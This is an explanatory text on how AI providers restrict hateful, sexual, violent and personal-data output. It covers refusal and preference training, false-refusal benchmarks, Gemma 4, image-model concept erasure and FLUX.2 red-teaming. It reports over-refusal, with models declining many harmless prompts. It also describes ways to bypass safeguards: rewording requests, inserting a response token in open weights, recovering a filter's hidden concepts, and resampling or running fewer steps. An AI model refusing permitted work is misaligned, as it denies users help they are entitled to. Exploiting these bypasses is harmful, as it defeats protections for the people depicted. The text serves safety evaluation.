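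The result also looks less attractive for open-weight models, because steering, which produced the best scores, is applied while the model runs, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Preference training changes the weights, so its drop from 38.9 to 27.5 is the more relevant figure. A provider that also publishes its base model would be publishing the version that scored 49.5. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes base versions of Gemma 4.

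Maini's and Li's teams agree that the cleanest training text did not produce the best model, but they differ on what to add to it. Rewritten pages seem the better choice for a provider that releases its base model. A sensible filter would remove illegal material and the most extreme pages but keep text that discusses abuse. The provider would then train in most of the content restrictions during post-training.

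### Training on refusals

The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. The provider collects requests, writes a good reply to each, and trains the model to reproduce those replies. For disallowed requests, the good reply is a refusal. Training on these refusals makes the model more likely to refuse any request that resembles the disallowed examples, including many harmless requests.

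Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, measured this with Llama 3 8B. They started with ordinary conversations from UltraChat and added about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset that covers safety and other reasons to decline, such as missing information. In a second version, they also added about 1,000 requests that resemble the refused ones but deserve an answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe requests refused | Near-misses refused |
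|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and near-misses | 99.2% | 18.2% |

Training on near-misses (acceptable requests that resemble prohibited ones) cut false refusals by over 40% without letting through any more unsafe requests. Refusals can also spread to unrelated subjects. When the researchers trained a model to decline only questions about events after its training data ended, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Including answered near-misses in the training data prevented this. A provider that trains a model to refuse hate speech should therefore train it to answer many requests involving quotation, counter-speech and history teaching.

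### Training on preferences

A provider can also show the model two replies to the same request and train it to prefer one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a popular method for this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. For a request x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The setting β controls how strongly a given shift in the probabilities counts.

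Suppose a user asks for a new poster that compares a religious group to vermin. The preferred reply is a refusal that offers to explain how such propaganda works, and the rejected reply is the poster. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

Later in training, the log-ratio might be +2 for the refusal, making it about 7 times as likely as before, and −3 for the poster, making it about one-twentieth as likely. The difference is 2 − (−3) = 5. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The pair now pushes the weights about a quarter less hard than at the start, because the push is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid. With β at 0.5, the same shift would give a loss of only 0.08, leaving little for further training to reduce.

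The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, even though the refusal had become less likely too. The provider therefore has to sample replies to find out whether the model refuses more often, because a falling loss doesn't prove that it does. Jain and colleagues found in early tests that DPO needed supervised fine-tuning first to produce the refusals they wanted.

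To reduce false refusals, a provider can reverse the pair for an allowed request. If a teacher asks how Nazi posters portrayed Jews, the explanation becomes the preferred reply and the refusal the rejected one. Without enough of these pairs, a model can end up refusing many safe requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) includes tests of several versions of a Gemma model on XSTest, the set of safe prompts that look dangerous. The base model refused 0.4% of them, a version with supervised fine-tuning refused 36.0%, and one trained with ORPO, another preference method, refused 31.6%. A version trained with Ra-SFT, a different form of fine-tuning, avoided a large increase and refused only 0.8%.

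Some providers train safety separately and combine it with other abilities afterwards. Beam's developers fine-tuned one copy of their model for general ability and another for safety, then used both as teachers for the final model. This lets two teams work in parallel, although the final model can still learn to be too cautious from the safety teacher.

Refusal training fails most clearly when a user rewords a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 two questions about setting off a firework compound from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It had learned to react to the apparent intent of the request, which a user can easily disguise. A provider can test for this by writing each disallowed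 request in several tones and checking whether the model refuses some versions and answers others.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI responded with a method it calls safe completions, which it used for GPT-5. The trainers judge whether the model's answer would cause harm, regardless of how the request sounds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. To produce the examples, OpenAI gives a model the written policy along with each request. It then removes the policy from the examples, so the new model has to learn the rules from the answers.

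Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes replies and training makes those with high rewards more likely. One grader gives each reply a safety score s from 0 to 1, and another gives a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is r = h × s. Suppose a user asks what neo-Nazi recruiters tell teenagers. The scores below are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
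| A recruitment speech ready to use | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The usual themes, and how parents can respond | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a harmful reply gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward, which discourages the model from refusing whenever it is unsure.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, covering illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many other ways, a fairer comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on the others.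 Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered safe alternatives.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% posing moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

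Safe completions probably suit dangerous instructions better than hate speech. An answer about explosives can stay general, but a slur or racist joke is offensive however short it is. Most of the ambiguous requests in OpenAI's test concerned illegal activity, so they provide little evidence about borderline requests for hateful or sexual text. However, the version with safe completions handled malicious requests for hate speech more safely.

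Safe completions can also hide a false refusal. A novelist who asks for a villain's speech may get a polite essay on prejudice. A test that counts refusals would record that essay as an answer, so a provider should have people or a grading model rate how well replies to allowed requests do what the user asked. Other researchers have kept the refusal and tried to improve its wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives once a request has triggered a refusal.

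### Refusals with an adjustable threshold

The methods described so far fix the refusal rate during training, so a provider has to retrain the model to change it. Jain and colleagues made the rate adjustable after training. They put a special refusal token at the start of every refusal in the training data and a response token at the start of every other reply. The trained model starts each reply by assigning a probability to the refusal token. Whoever runs the model sets a threshold, and if the probability is above it, the software inserts the refusal token and the model almost always goes on to refuse.

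Suppose the model assigns the token a probability of 0.3 when a user requests a crude joke about a politician. A children's tutor with T set to 0.1 would decline, while a satire site with T set to 0.5 would write the joke. Setting T involves the same trade-off as setting the filter threshold in the travel chatbot, except that the score comes from the model itself.

Adding the tokens to the training data lowered the refusal rate for near-misses from 18.2% to 13.3%, even without a threshold. Setting the threshold T to 0.1 then raised the refusal rate for unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised false refusals to 22.8%, which is a poor trade-off for most products.

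A separate token for each kind of refusal works better. Lowering the threshold for just two of CoCoNot's five categories raised refusals in those categories by 5 and 8 percentage points, while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A provider could likewise give hate speech and sexual content their own settings. The categories would have to be distinct, because one of CoCoNot's overlapped with the others and its token had little effect.

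The reply doesn't always match the token. In 29 of 1,048 cases the model produced the refusal token and then answered, and in 46 of 323 cases it produced the response token and then refused. Many of the 29 were harmless, such as replies that said the model has no opinions and then summarized the evidence. Before using the tokens to count refusals, a developer should still compare them with the full replies.

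Refusal tokens help an honest application developer far more than they restrain a hostile user. Jain and colleagues point out that a user who can insert the response token may bypass the refusal. They assume that a company's service would prevent this, but anyone running a model with open weights can insert the token.

Maini and colleagues instead scattered a warning token through the harmful pages during pretraining, inserting it at about 5% of positions without replacing any text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token. With this search and the rewritten data, the violation rate after the maths training fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only in fine-tuning. The search, like steering, protects only people whose software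 uses it.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Another approach changes the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues published a well-known version, called circuit breakers, in 2024. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains on two collections of text. Training penalises internal activity that still points in the same direction as the copy's on harmful text, and any departure from the copy's activity on harmless text. If a user tricks the trained model into starting a harmful answer, the rest tends to be incoherent because the internal activity needed to continue it has changed.

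This training doesn't depend on the model recognising a bad request, so it can help when a disguised request gets past a refusal. The damage to harmless subjects depends heavily on the harmless collection. If it contains no crime fiction or sexual health advice, training may damage those subjects along with the harmful ones. A test that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss this damage, because garbled text contains no apology. The provider needs to read or grade the replies to borderline requests to check whether they make sense, as well as whether they are refusals.

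Li's steering experiments give a rough idea of what intervening in a model's internal activity can achieve. The researchers used an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Strong steering reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% on the model trained on clean text, and from 82% to 38.5% on the model trained with 10% 4chan posts. It also made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

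### Benchmarks for false refusals

XSTest, which appeared in 2023, is still the usual test for false refusals, but it no longer distinguishes between the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026, using thousands of prompts from ten public test sets. The models answered nearly all the prompts in the classic sets of safe prompts that look unsafe. XSTest can still identify a badly trained model, as shown by the open Gemma versions that refused about a third of its prompts.

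Harder and more specialised tests give very different results. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers requests about biological research, from routine to risky. On the same prompts, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Amazon Nova Pro to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight models. These overall rates include risky prompts, so a low figure isn't necessarily good. Refusal rates on the harmless prompts are more informative, and three models refused over half of those prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain as a response to risk.

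These figures show that a good XSTest score is a poor guide to how a model handles requests in a particular field. Biology is an unusually sensitive subject, and the figures don't show how the models treat satire or sexual health. A developer building a tool for moderators or novelists should write a few hundred allowed requests from that field and test the model on them.

The way researchers count refusals can also change the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that the fine-tuned Gemma model refused 36.0% of XSTest prompts when refusals were counted by searching for refusal phrases. The figure was 0.0% when they were counted with Llama Guard 3, a guard model that labels text as safe or unsafe, because a refusal to answer a harmless question is safe text. Jordan was more careful, counting a refusal only when two grading models agreed and recording blocks by the provider's filters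 separately. Jordan also repeated many of the refused prompts, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

### Gemma 4 as a documented case

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, in sizes from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. Its documents describe restrictions at both stages of training but omit most of the details another provider would need to copy the restrictions.

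Google DeepMind says it filters pretraining data for child sexual abuse material at several stages, removes certain personal and sensitive data, and filters further for quality and safety. It doesn't disclose the classifiers, the thresholds or the share of text removed. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the EU, adds that filtering "may" cover pornographic and violent content, which leaves unclear whether Google removed such content or how much. *gemma 4*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gives the summary a C.

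The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Google removed post-training examples containing unsafe or toxic replies or certain personal information. Google also added examples of refusals and cautious answers, but to reduce invented facts rather than block harmful content. For content safety, the report mentions only "train-time mitigations" that align the models with Google's policies. It doesn't say whether these included preference pairs, safe completions or any other method described above.

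The policies cover child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment, and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. They cover violence only when it involves real-world harm or encourages attacks on people, so they don't rule out crime fiction. The rule on sexually explicit content is broader than the placement test in the previous section supports, because a clinic or a publisher of romance novels may need some of that material.

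Google ran its safety tests with filters switched off, using automated methods and human reviewers. It reports "minimal policy violations" for text and image inputs across all model sizes, and major improvements over Gemma 3 in every category. It also describes unjustified refusals as low. Google doesn't publish violation rates, false refusal rates or test prompts, so nobody outside the company can check how large the improvement was or how it affected unjustified refusals.

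*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) gives some outside support for the claim of improvement. In its tests, Gemma 4 resisted attacks better than the two generations before it, though much less well in some categories than in others. A developer who wants to use Gemma 4 still has to measure how often it violates the product's own policy and how often it refuses requests the policy allows. Testing the model alone first shows what each filter added later changes.

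## Restricting sexual and violent output in image generators

A chatbot can answer a question about explosives and leave out the dangerous details, but an image generator has far fewer ways to fulfill only the safe part of a request. A sexual picture of a real woman who never agreed to it is itself harmful, whatever the prompt. Many countries also make it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if nobody else ever sees it.

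Image generators can also produce unlawful images after training only on lawful ones. A model may learn what naked adults look like from legal pornography and what children look like from family photographs, and then combine the two. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a report by FLUX developer Black Forest Labs, gives this risk as a reason to filter legal pornography out of training data as well as known CSAM. Many generators now edit photographs too, so a user can upload a picture of a classmate without naming or describing her. An input filter that reads only the prompt then has little information about who is in the picture.

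Violent images differ in that most do no harm just by existing. War museums, news sites and horror publishers all need some of them, so under the placement test described earlier, violence should be filtered mostly in the application.

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and the half-finished image to predict how to change the image. A provider can restrict the output by choosing the training images, changing the model's predictions for certain prompts, or supplying a filter that checks the finished image.

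### Removing images from the training data

The provider first computes a hash of every image it has collected and compares these hashes with those of known child sexual abuse material. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the internet, help with this step. The provider then runs a classifier that scores the remaining images for nudity and sexual activity, and drops those above a threshold. It trains the model only after these steps.

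Hash matching misses new images, and the classifier removes some acceptable images while letting through some it should remove. A strict threshold will remove breastfeeding, medical illustrations and many classical paintings. Maini and colleagues' strictest text filter gave the worst result, but removing pornography from the training data probably harms an image generator less than a text model, because an image generator doesn't have to discuss the subject.

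This method suits open-weight models because it changes what the model learns, which a user can't switch off. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) argue in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that careful selection of training data is probably much more effective than any output filter, though they did not test the two against each other.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that the provider has to decide what to exclude before training. If it later discovers a new category of unwanted images, it has to clean the data and train the model again. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider this impractical because of the cost. Providers therefore also need a way to alter a model they have already trained.

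### Suppressing a concept in the finished model

Concept suppression, which researchers usually call concept erasure, makes a trained model worse at drawing one particular thing. Many methods build on a technique called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which keeps a frozen copy of the model and fine-tunes the original against it. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write its loss in roughly this form:

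loss = ‖v(z, c) − [v₀(z, ∅) − η × (v₀(z, c) − v₀(z, ∅))]‖²

Here z is a half-finished image, c is the unwanted concept (such as "nudity") and ∅ is an empty prompt. The model in training predicts the change v, and the frozen copy predicts v₀. The difference v₀(z, c) − v₀(z, ∅) is how the word "nudity" changes the frozen copy's prediction. Training pushes v in the opposite direction, and η sets how far.

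This example uses one number, though a real prediction contains thousands. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.8 for "nudity", so the word adds 0.6. With η at 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The new model starts out identical to the copy, so it predicts 0.8 for "nudity" and its loss is 1.2² = 1.44. If training lowers that prediction to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.5² = 0.25. Training usually takes only 100 to 200 rounds, so it is practical for a provider to repeat it when testers find a problem.

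Ziv and Sharif tried three suppression methods on FLUX Dev, an older open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. They gave each version 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and counted how many of the images two detectors flagged. The detectors were NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and the Stable Diffusion filter, which compares the whole image with a set of sexual concepts.

| Treatment of FLUX Dev | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the Stable Diffusion filter |
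|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 5.7% | 32.5% |
| EraseAnything | 8.2% | 45.5% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 56.9% |

ESD worked best on both measures and barely changed the ratings that a model predicted people would give harmless images. But the detectors differ so much that a provider could truthfully report the share of images still unsafe as either 6% or 33%. Published rates for image models therefore mean little unless the provider names the detector.

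The figures also cover only one attempt at each prompt, while someone running the model at home can make many. When Ziv and Sharif generated five images per prompt with the EraseAnything version and counted any prompt that produced at least one unsafe image, the rate measured by NudeNet rose from 8.2% to 25.5%.

Unwanted output is harder to suppress in faster versions of a model. Providers often publish a distilled version, which they train to imitate the original in a few large steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large normally takes 28 steps, while its distilled version, Turbo, takes four. Without suppression, NudeNet flagged 24.3% of Large's images and 32.3% of Turbo's. After ESD, the rates were 8.2% and 15.0%.

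Running an ordinary model for fewer steps had a similar but smaller effect. The EraseAnything version of FLUX Dev went from 8.2% to 10.0% when Ziv and Sharif cut its steps from 50 to 16. Anyone running open weights can choose the number of steps, so a provider should test its restrictions at low step counts as well as the recommended one.

Part of the problem is that distilled models are more sensitive to small changes in their weights, so an edit designed for the slow model can disrupt image generation in a fast one. Ziv and Sharif's method, DICE, trains on half-finished images like those used in distillation and keeps harmless images close to what the fast model produced before the edit. On FLUX Schnell, another fast model, it left 4.6% of images unsafe, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tried.

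Suppression has been less successful with objects. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on FLUX Schnell with guns, knives and drugs. Their method switches off selected neurons, the small units of a network, instead of adjusting all the weights slightly. It compares only the finished images. A prompt for a gun should produce what the original model generates from an empty prompt, while a harmless prompt should produce the same image as before.

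On a test of whether images contained the requested object, the unaltered model scored 100%, compared with 78% after ESD and 43% after the new method. The new method also did less damage to image quality, scoring 43.6 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 56.3 for ESD and 40.4 for the original model. But a model that still draws the gun more than two times in five is hardly restricted, and suppressing guns completely would also block legitimate uses, such as covers for crime novels. Suppression makes more sense for sexual images of real people, which few products need.

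### Checking each finished image

The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, included a filter with it in 2022. Nobody had documented how the filter worked, so Rando and colleagues used its code to find out.

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a photograph of a dog gets an embedding similar to that of the word "dog". When Stable Diffusion finishes an image, the filter computes its 768-number embedding and compares it with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts. If the image is too similar to any of them, the user gets a black square.

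The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. If an image had the embedding (−2, −1, 2) and the concept "nude" had (2, 3, 6), the top line would be −4 − 3 + 12 = 5. The lengths would be 3 and 7, so the similarity would be 5/21, or about 0.24. The filter would block this image because the threshold for "nude" is 0.19.

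Each concept has its own threshold, from 0.18 for "sexual" to 0.22 for "naked child". The filter also stores three "special care" concepts, all describing children. If an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the other thresholds by 0.01. The table shows the filter's real thresholds with invented scores.

| Image | "Sexual" (0.18) | "Nude" (0.19) | "Young child" (0.22) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
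| Naked adult in a studio | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 | Blocked |
| Adults in swimwear at a pool | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.12 | Shown |
| Family in swimwear at the same pool | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.25 | Blocked, as the "nude" threshold drops to 0.18 |
| Man bleeding from a stab wound | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Shown |

The filter's largest gap, shown in the last row, was violence. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so it could not detect violence or gore, including violence against children. Application developers could not easily discover this because the filter contained only the concepts' embeddings, not the words behind them. The filter's developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by running lists of likely words through CLIP, which took about a minute on one graphics processor.

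The filter also blocked some harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers changed the name to Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. CLIP apparently placed the Trump images close to the concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). The filter also uses a single embedding for the whole picture, so an explicit detail counts for less in a crowded scene. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing each image into parts and checking them separately.

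Developers still use this filter. The licence for Krea's open image model, Krea 2, requires developers to filter content and gives the Stable Diffusion filter as an example of a suitable classifier. A developer who chooses it may not realise that it doesn't check for violence. Newer designs compare more than one concept at a time. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), for example, adds a small network on top of CLIP and compares each prompt with sets of harmful and harmless concepts, which should help it tell a swimsuit from a nude.

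### How Black Forest Labs restricted FLUX.2

FLUX.2, a family of image models that Black Forest Labs (2025) launched in November 2025, combines all three methods. It has five open-weight versions, all of which can generate images from text and edit uploaded pictures. The largest, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters. The other four, called klein, have 4 or 9 billion and can run on a good home computer.

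In its model card for FLUX.2 dev, Black Forest Labs says it filtered the training data for several categories of sexual images and, with the Internet Watch Foundation, for known CSAM. According to its earlier *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025), the company also uses its own technology to find unsafe images. Outsiders can't check how well any of this worked. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates the openness of AI models, found no data sheet or scientific paper for FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs (2026) discloses only a little more about the newer FLUX 3, putting the training set at more than a billion images and calling some of its sources "safety-filtered".

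After pretraining, the company fine-tuned the models several times to suppress certain concepts and behaviours. It aimed to prevent users from requesting child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery in a text prompt, or from turning an uploaded photograph into either. The second kind of misuse includes "nudification", or digitally undressing someone, and an EU ban now covers apps that do this. The company doesn't name the suppression method in the model card, so another provider could not copy it.

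The company also put filters in the download repository to check inputs and outputs for "NSFW" content and for material that infringes intellectual property. On its hosted service, Black Forest Labs runs further filters, some from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive. It lets developers adjust the gore filter there to suit their product, which fits the placement test. However, the card mentions gore only for the hosted service, so a developer who downloads the weights for a children's app should plan to add a violence filter.

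### What the commissioned tests found

Black Forest Labs hired a contractor, Cinder, to attack the models before each release. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and the company used the results to decide what to fix next. According to its report, the comparison across models used about 3,800 prompts. The final test of FLUX.2 dev, which came before that comparison, used about 2,800, according to the model card.

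Some prompts were direct requests for disallowed images. Others hid the request in a harmless context, used indirect or scrambled language, requested visual substitutes, or listed features that were each acceptable but could together produce a disallowed image. In the editing tests, the model received one or more photographs with instructions to undress a person, make someone look younger, or merge several people or pictures into one disallowed image.

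People then labelled the outputs. They counted an image as possible NCII based on factors such as whether it showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. For possible CSAM, they considered apparent age, any nudity in the image, and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model avoided the request, for example by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or covering part of it. Human labelling is slow, but it was the right choice because NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter disagreed so much.

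The company reports that fine-tuning cut the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. It also reports that the five released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The klein models had the fewest.

These differences are large, but the report gives each model's rate only as a share of the rate for Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, the worst in the test, and omits Hunyuan's own rate. If Hunyuan produced disallowed images for 60% of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would still do so for 6%, or about 230 of 3,800. If Hunyuan's rate was 10%, the figure would be 1%, or 38. The reductions between checkpoints are also relative, so a model whose rate fell 77% from a high starting point can still fail more often than one that started low and didn't improve.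 The comparison is also slightly uneven because some models could only generate images or only edit them, and Cinder tested those on just that one task.

Black Forest Labs chose the contractor, set the task and published the results, and it had an interest in a good outcome. The results may still be right, and tests by outsiders with human labellers are better evidence than Google's unquantified claims about Gemma 4. But independent researchers would need the prompts, or at least the absolute rates, to confirm the tenfold difference.

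The tests also concentrated on disallowed requests, and the company publishes no rate of false refusals. A model could do well by refusing to draw any bare skin, and readers could not tell from the results. The company points to FLUX.2's high ratings for general image quality, but those ratings are little evidence of how it handles requests for life drawing, medical illustration or a photograph of a swimmer. A developer who needs such pictures would need to test for them separately.

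Klein's good results look surprising given Ziv and Sharif's finding that distilled models are less safe and harder to fix. The two studies tested different models, and one measured nudity while the other measured CSAM and NCII. The most likely explanation is that Black Forest Labs tested its models before, during and after distillation and kept fine-tuning them, whereas Ziv and Sharif mostly applied existing suppression methods to models that were already distilled. If so, providers can make fast models safe, but they can't assume that a fast version will keep the slow version's restrictions.

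Follow-up tests by Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, though the company gives no figures for this either. The tests did not directly measure what happens when someone alters the weights, for example with a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that people can share and add to a model. Black Forest Labs expects its restrictions to be harder to get round than those of other models. A later section covers whether suppressed concepts return after fine-tuning.

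The results apply only to the versions that Cinder tested. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a newer open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, under a different licence. Developers who switch to it need evidence from tests of that model.

### Which versions require a filter

Black Forest Labs backs up its supplied filters with licence terms, but only for some versions.

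| Version | Licence | Filters or manual review |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | Non-commercial, or a paid commercial licence | Required |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B and 9B Base | Non-commercial | Required |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B and 4B Base | Apache 2.0 | Encouraged |

Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, users must either run filters against unlawful and infringing content or have the output reviewed before sharing it. They may use the company's filters or their own. The licence also forbids them to generate CSAM or NCII or to remove the model's protections, and it ends automatically if they break any of its terms. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain nearly the same filter clause for the dev models, so the duty also applies to paying users.

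To enforce the duty, the company "may approach known deployers" of FLUX.2 dev at random and check that they have filters or reviewers. It also sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. Spot checks give deployers with public products a good reason to comply, but they can't reach someone who generates images privately. The company does not report how many checks it has made.

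The two 4-billion-parameter versions carry the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that lets people use, alter and sell software with few conditions. In its model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs encourages developers to use filters but does not require them to. The card also lists forbidden uses, including NCII, but states that nothing in it changes the licence. A business can therefore build on these versions without a filter and still comply with the licence, although the law on NCII still applies.

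The duty applies to the 9-billion-parameter klein models but not to the smaller ones. Black Forest Labs may have judged that the klein models did not need it because they had the fewest vulnerabilities, but that would not explain why it applies to the larger ones. Without the duty, the smaller models' restrictions depend almost entirely on the training data and fine-tuning. These models are also the easiest to run and alter on a home computer, and Cinder tested the restrictions only in unaltered models.

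## Keeping personal and financial data out of outputs

A filter for personal data has to account for the content of a reply and also for who is asking, whose data it is, and how the data reached the model. For example, a phone number looks the same whether a customer is checking her own booking or a stranger is asking about it.

### Two sources of a leak

If the travel company's chatbot gives a user somebody else's phone number, the model may have memorised it, meaning it learned the number from its training data well enough to reproduce it. Or the model may have received the number while running, from the user's message, a document the company's software added to the prompt, or a tool such as a booking search.

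Memorised data is stored in the model's weights, so the provider has to deal with it, and everyone who downloads the model gets whatever the provider missed. The application developer has to control data in prompts, because no change to the training data can remove it. A model trained on clean text can still copy a passport number out of a booking record, because it also copies from the prompt to fill in forms and summarise emails.

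Data can also move from one source to the other. If a company trains its next model on conversation logs, whatever customers typed becomes training data. Products that remember their users add another route. According to OpenAI help pages shown in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT may save details about a user without being asked, although OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to do this with sensitive information. Regulators have noticed both risks. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, reports talks with several global technology companies about agents, personalised tools and related model training.

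### How much personal data open models memorise

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the text that came just before a phone number in its training data and checking whether it continues with the right number. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 32 languages on three older open models whose training text is public. Each prompt contained the 100 tokens before the number.

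| Model | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | 0.23% (111) | 0.03% (17) |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion | 0.75% (364) | 0.19% (91) |
| mGPT3, 13 billion | 1.08% (527) | 0.23% (118) |

Luo and colleagues argue that even these low rates are too high, because many of the prompts give the answer away. They measure this with an overlap score, which is roughly:

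overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the target / length of the target

Suppose the target is the phone number 020 7946 0123 and the prompt contains the fax number 020 7946 0124. They share the first 10 of their 11 digits, so the overlap is 0.91, and a model that has never seen the phone number could still guess it. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers it reproduced and 0.18 for those it didn't. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the rates for both kinds of data fell to almost zero. When given a person's name and asked for their details, the model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time.

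The argument is convincing for email addresses. Anyone who knows that Anna Berg works at a company where addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname can work out hers. However, excluding the prompts with a high overlap also excludes any addresses in them that the model really had memorised. The models are also small and old, and Luo and colleagues note that earlier studies found more memorisation in larger models and for text that appears many times.

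*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues instead that extraction tests find too little, because a model may have memorised text that no test prompt brought out. It cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, though these are averages for particular models and test methods. It also argues that extraction can only produce text the model has memorised, which seems to contradict Luo's team.

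Both can be right, because they concern text of different lengths. A model can easily guess a short email address, but it is very unlikely to guess a whole paragraph word for word. A provider that tests for leaked phone numbers and addresses should therefore include a control group of details that were not in the training data. If the model produces those just as often, it is guessing.

Fine-tuning can add new personal data to a model, for example when a company trains it on old customer emails. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) measures leaks of this data with two rates. If the fine-tuning data contains 1,000 email addresses, and the model has trained on 400 of them so far and leaks 8, the total extraction rate is 0.8% and the seen extraction rate is 2%. The seen rate is more useful partway through training, since the model can't have memorised addresses it has not yet been trained on.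 The paper counts only addresses in the form firstname.lastname@domain, so a company whose customers use nicknames in their addresses would need a broader pattern.

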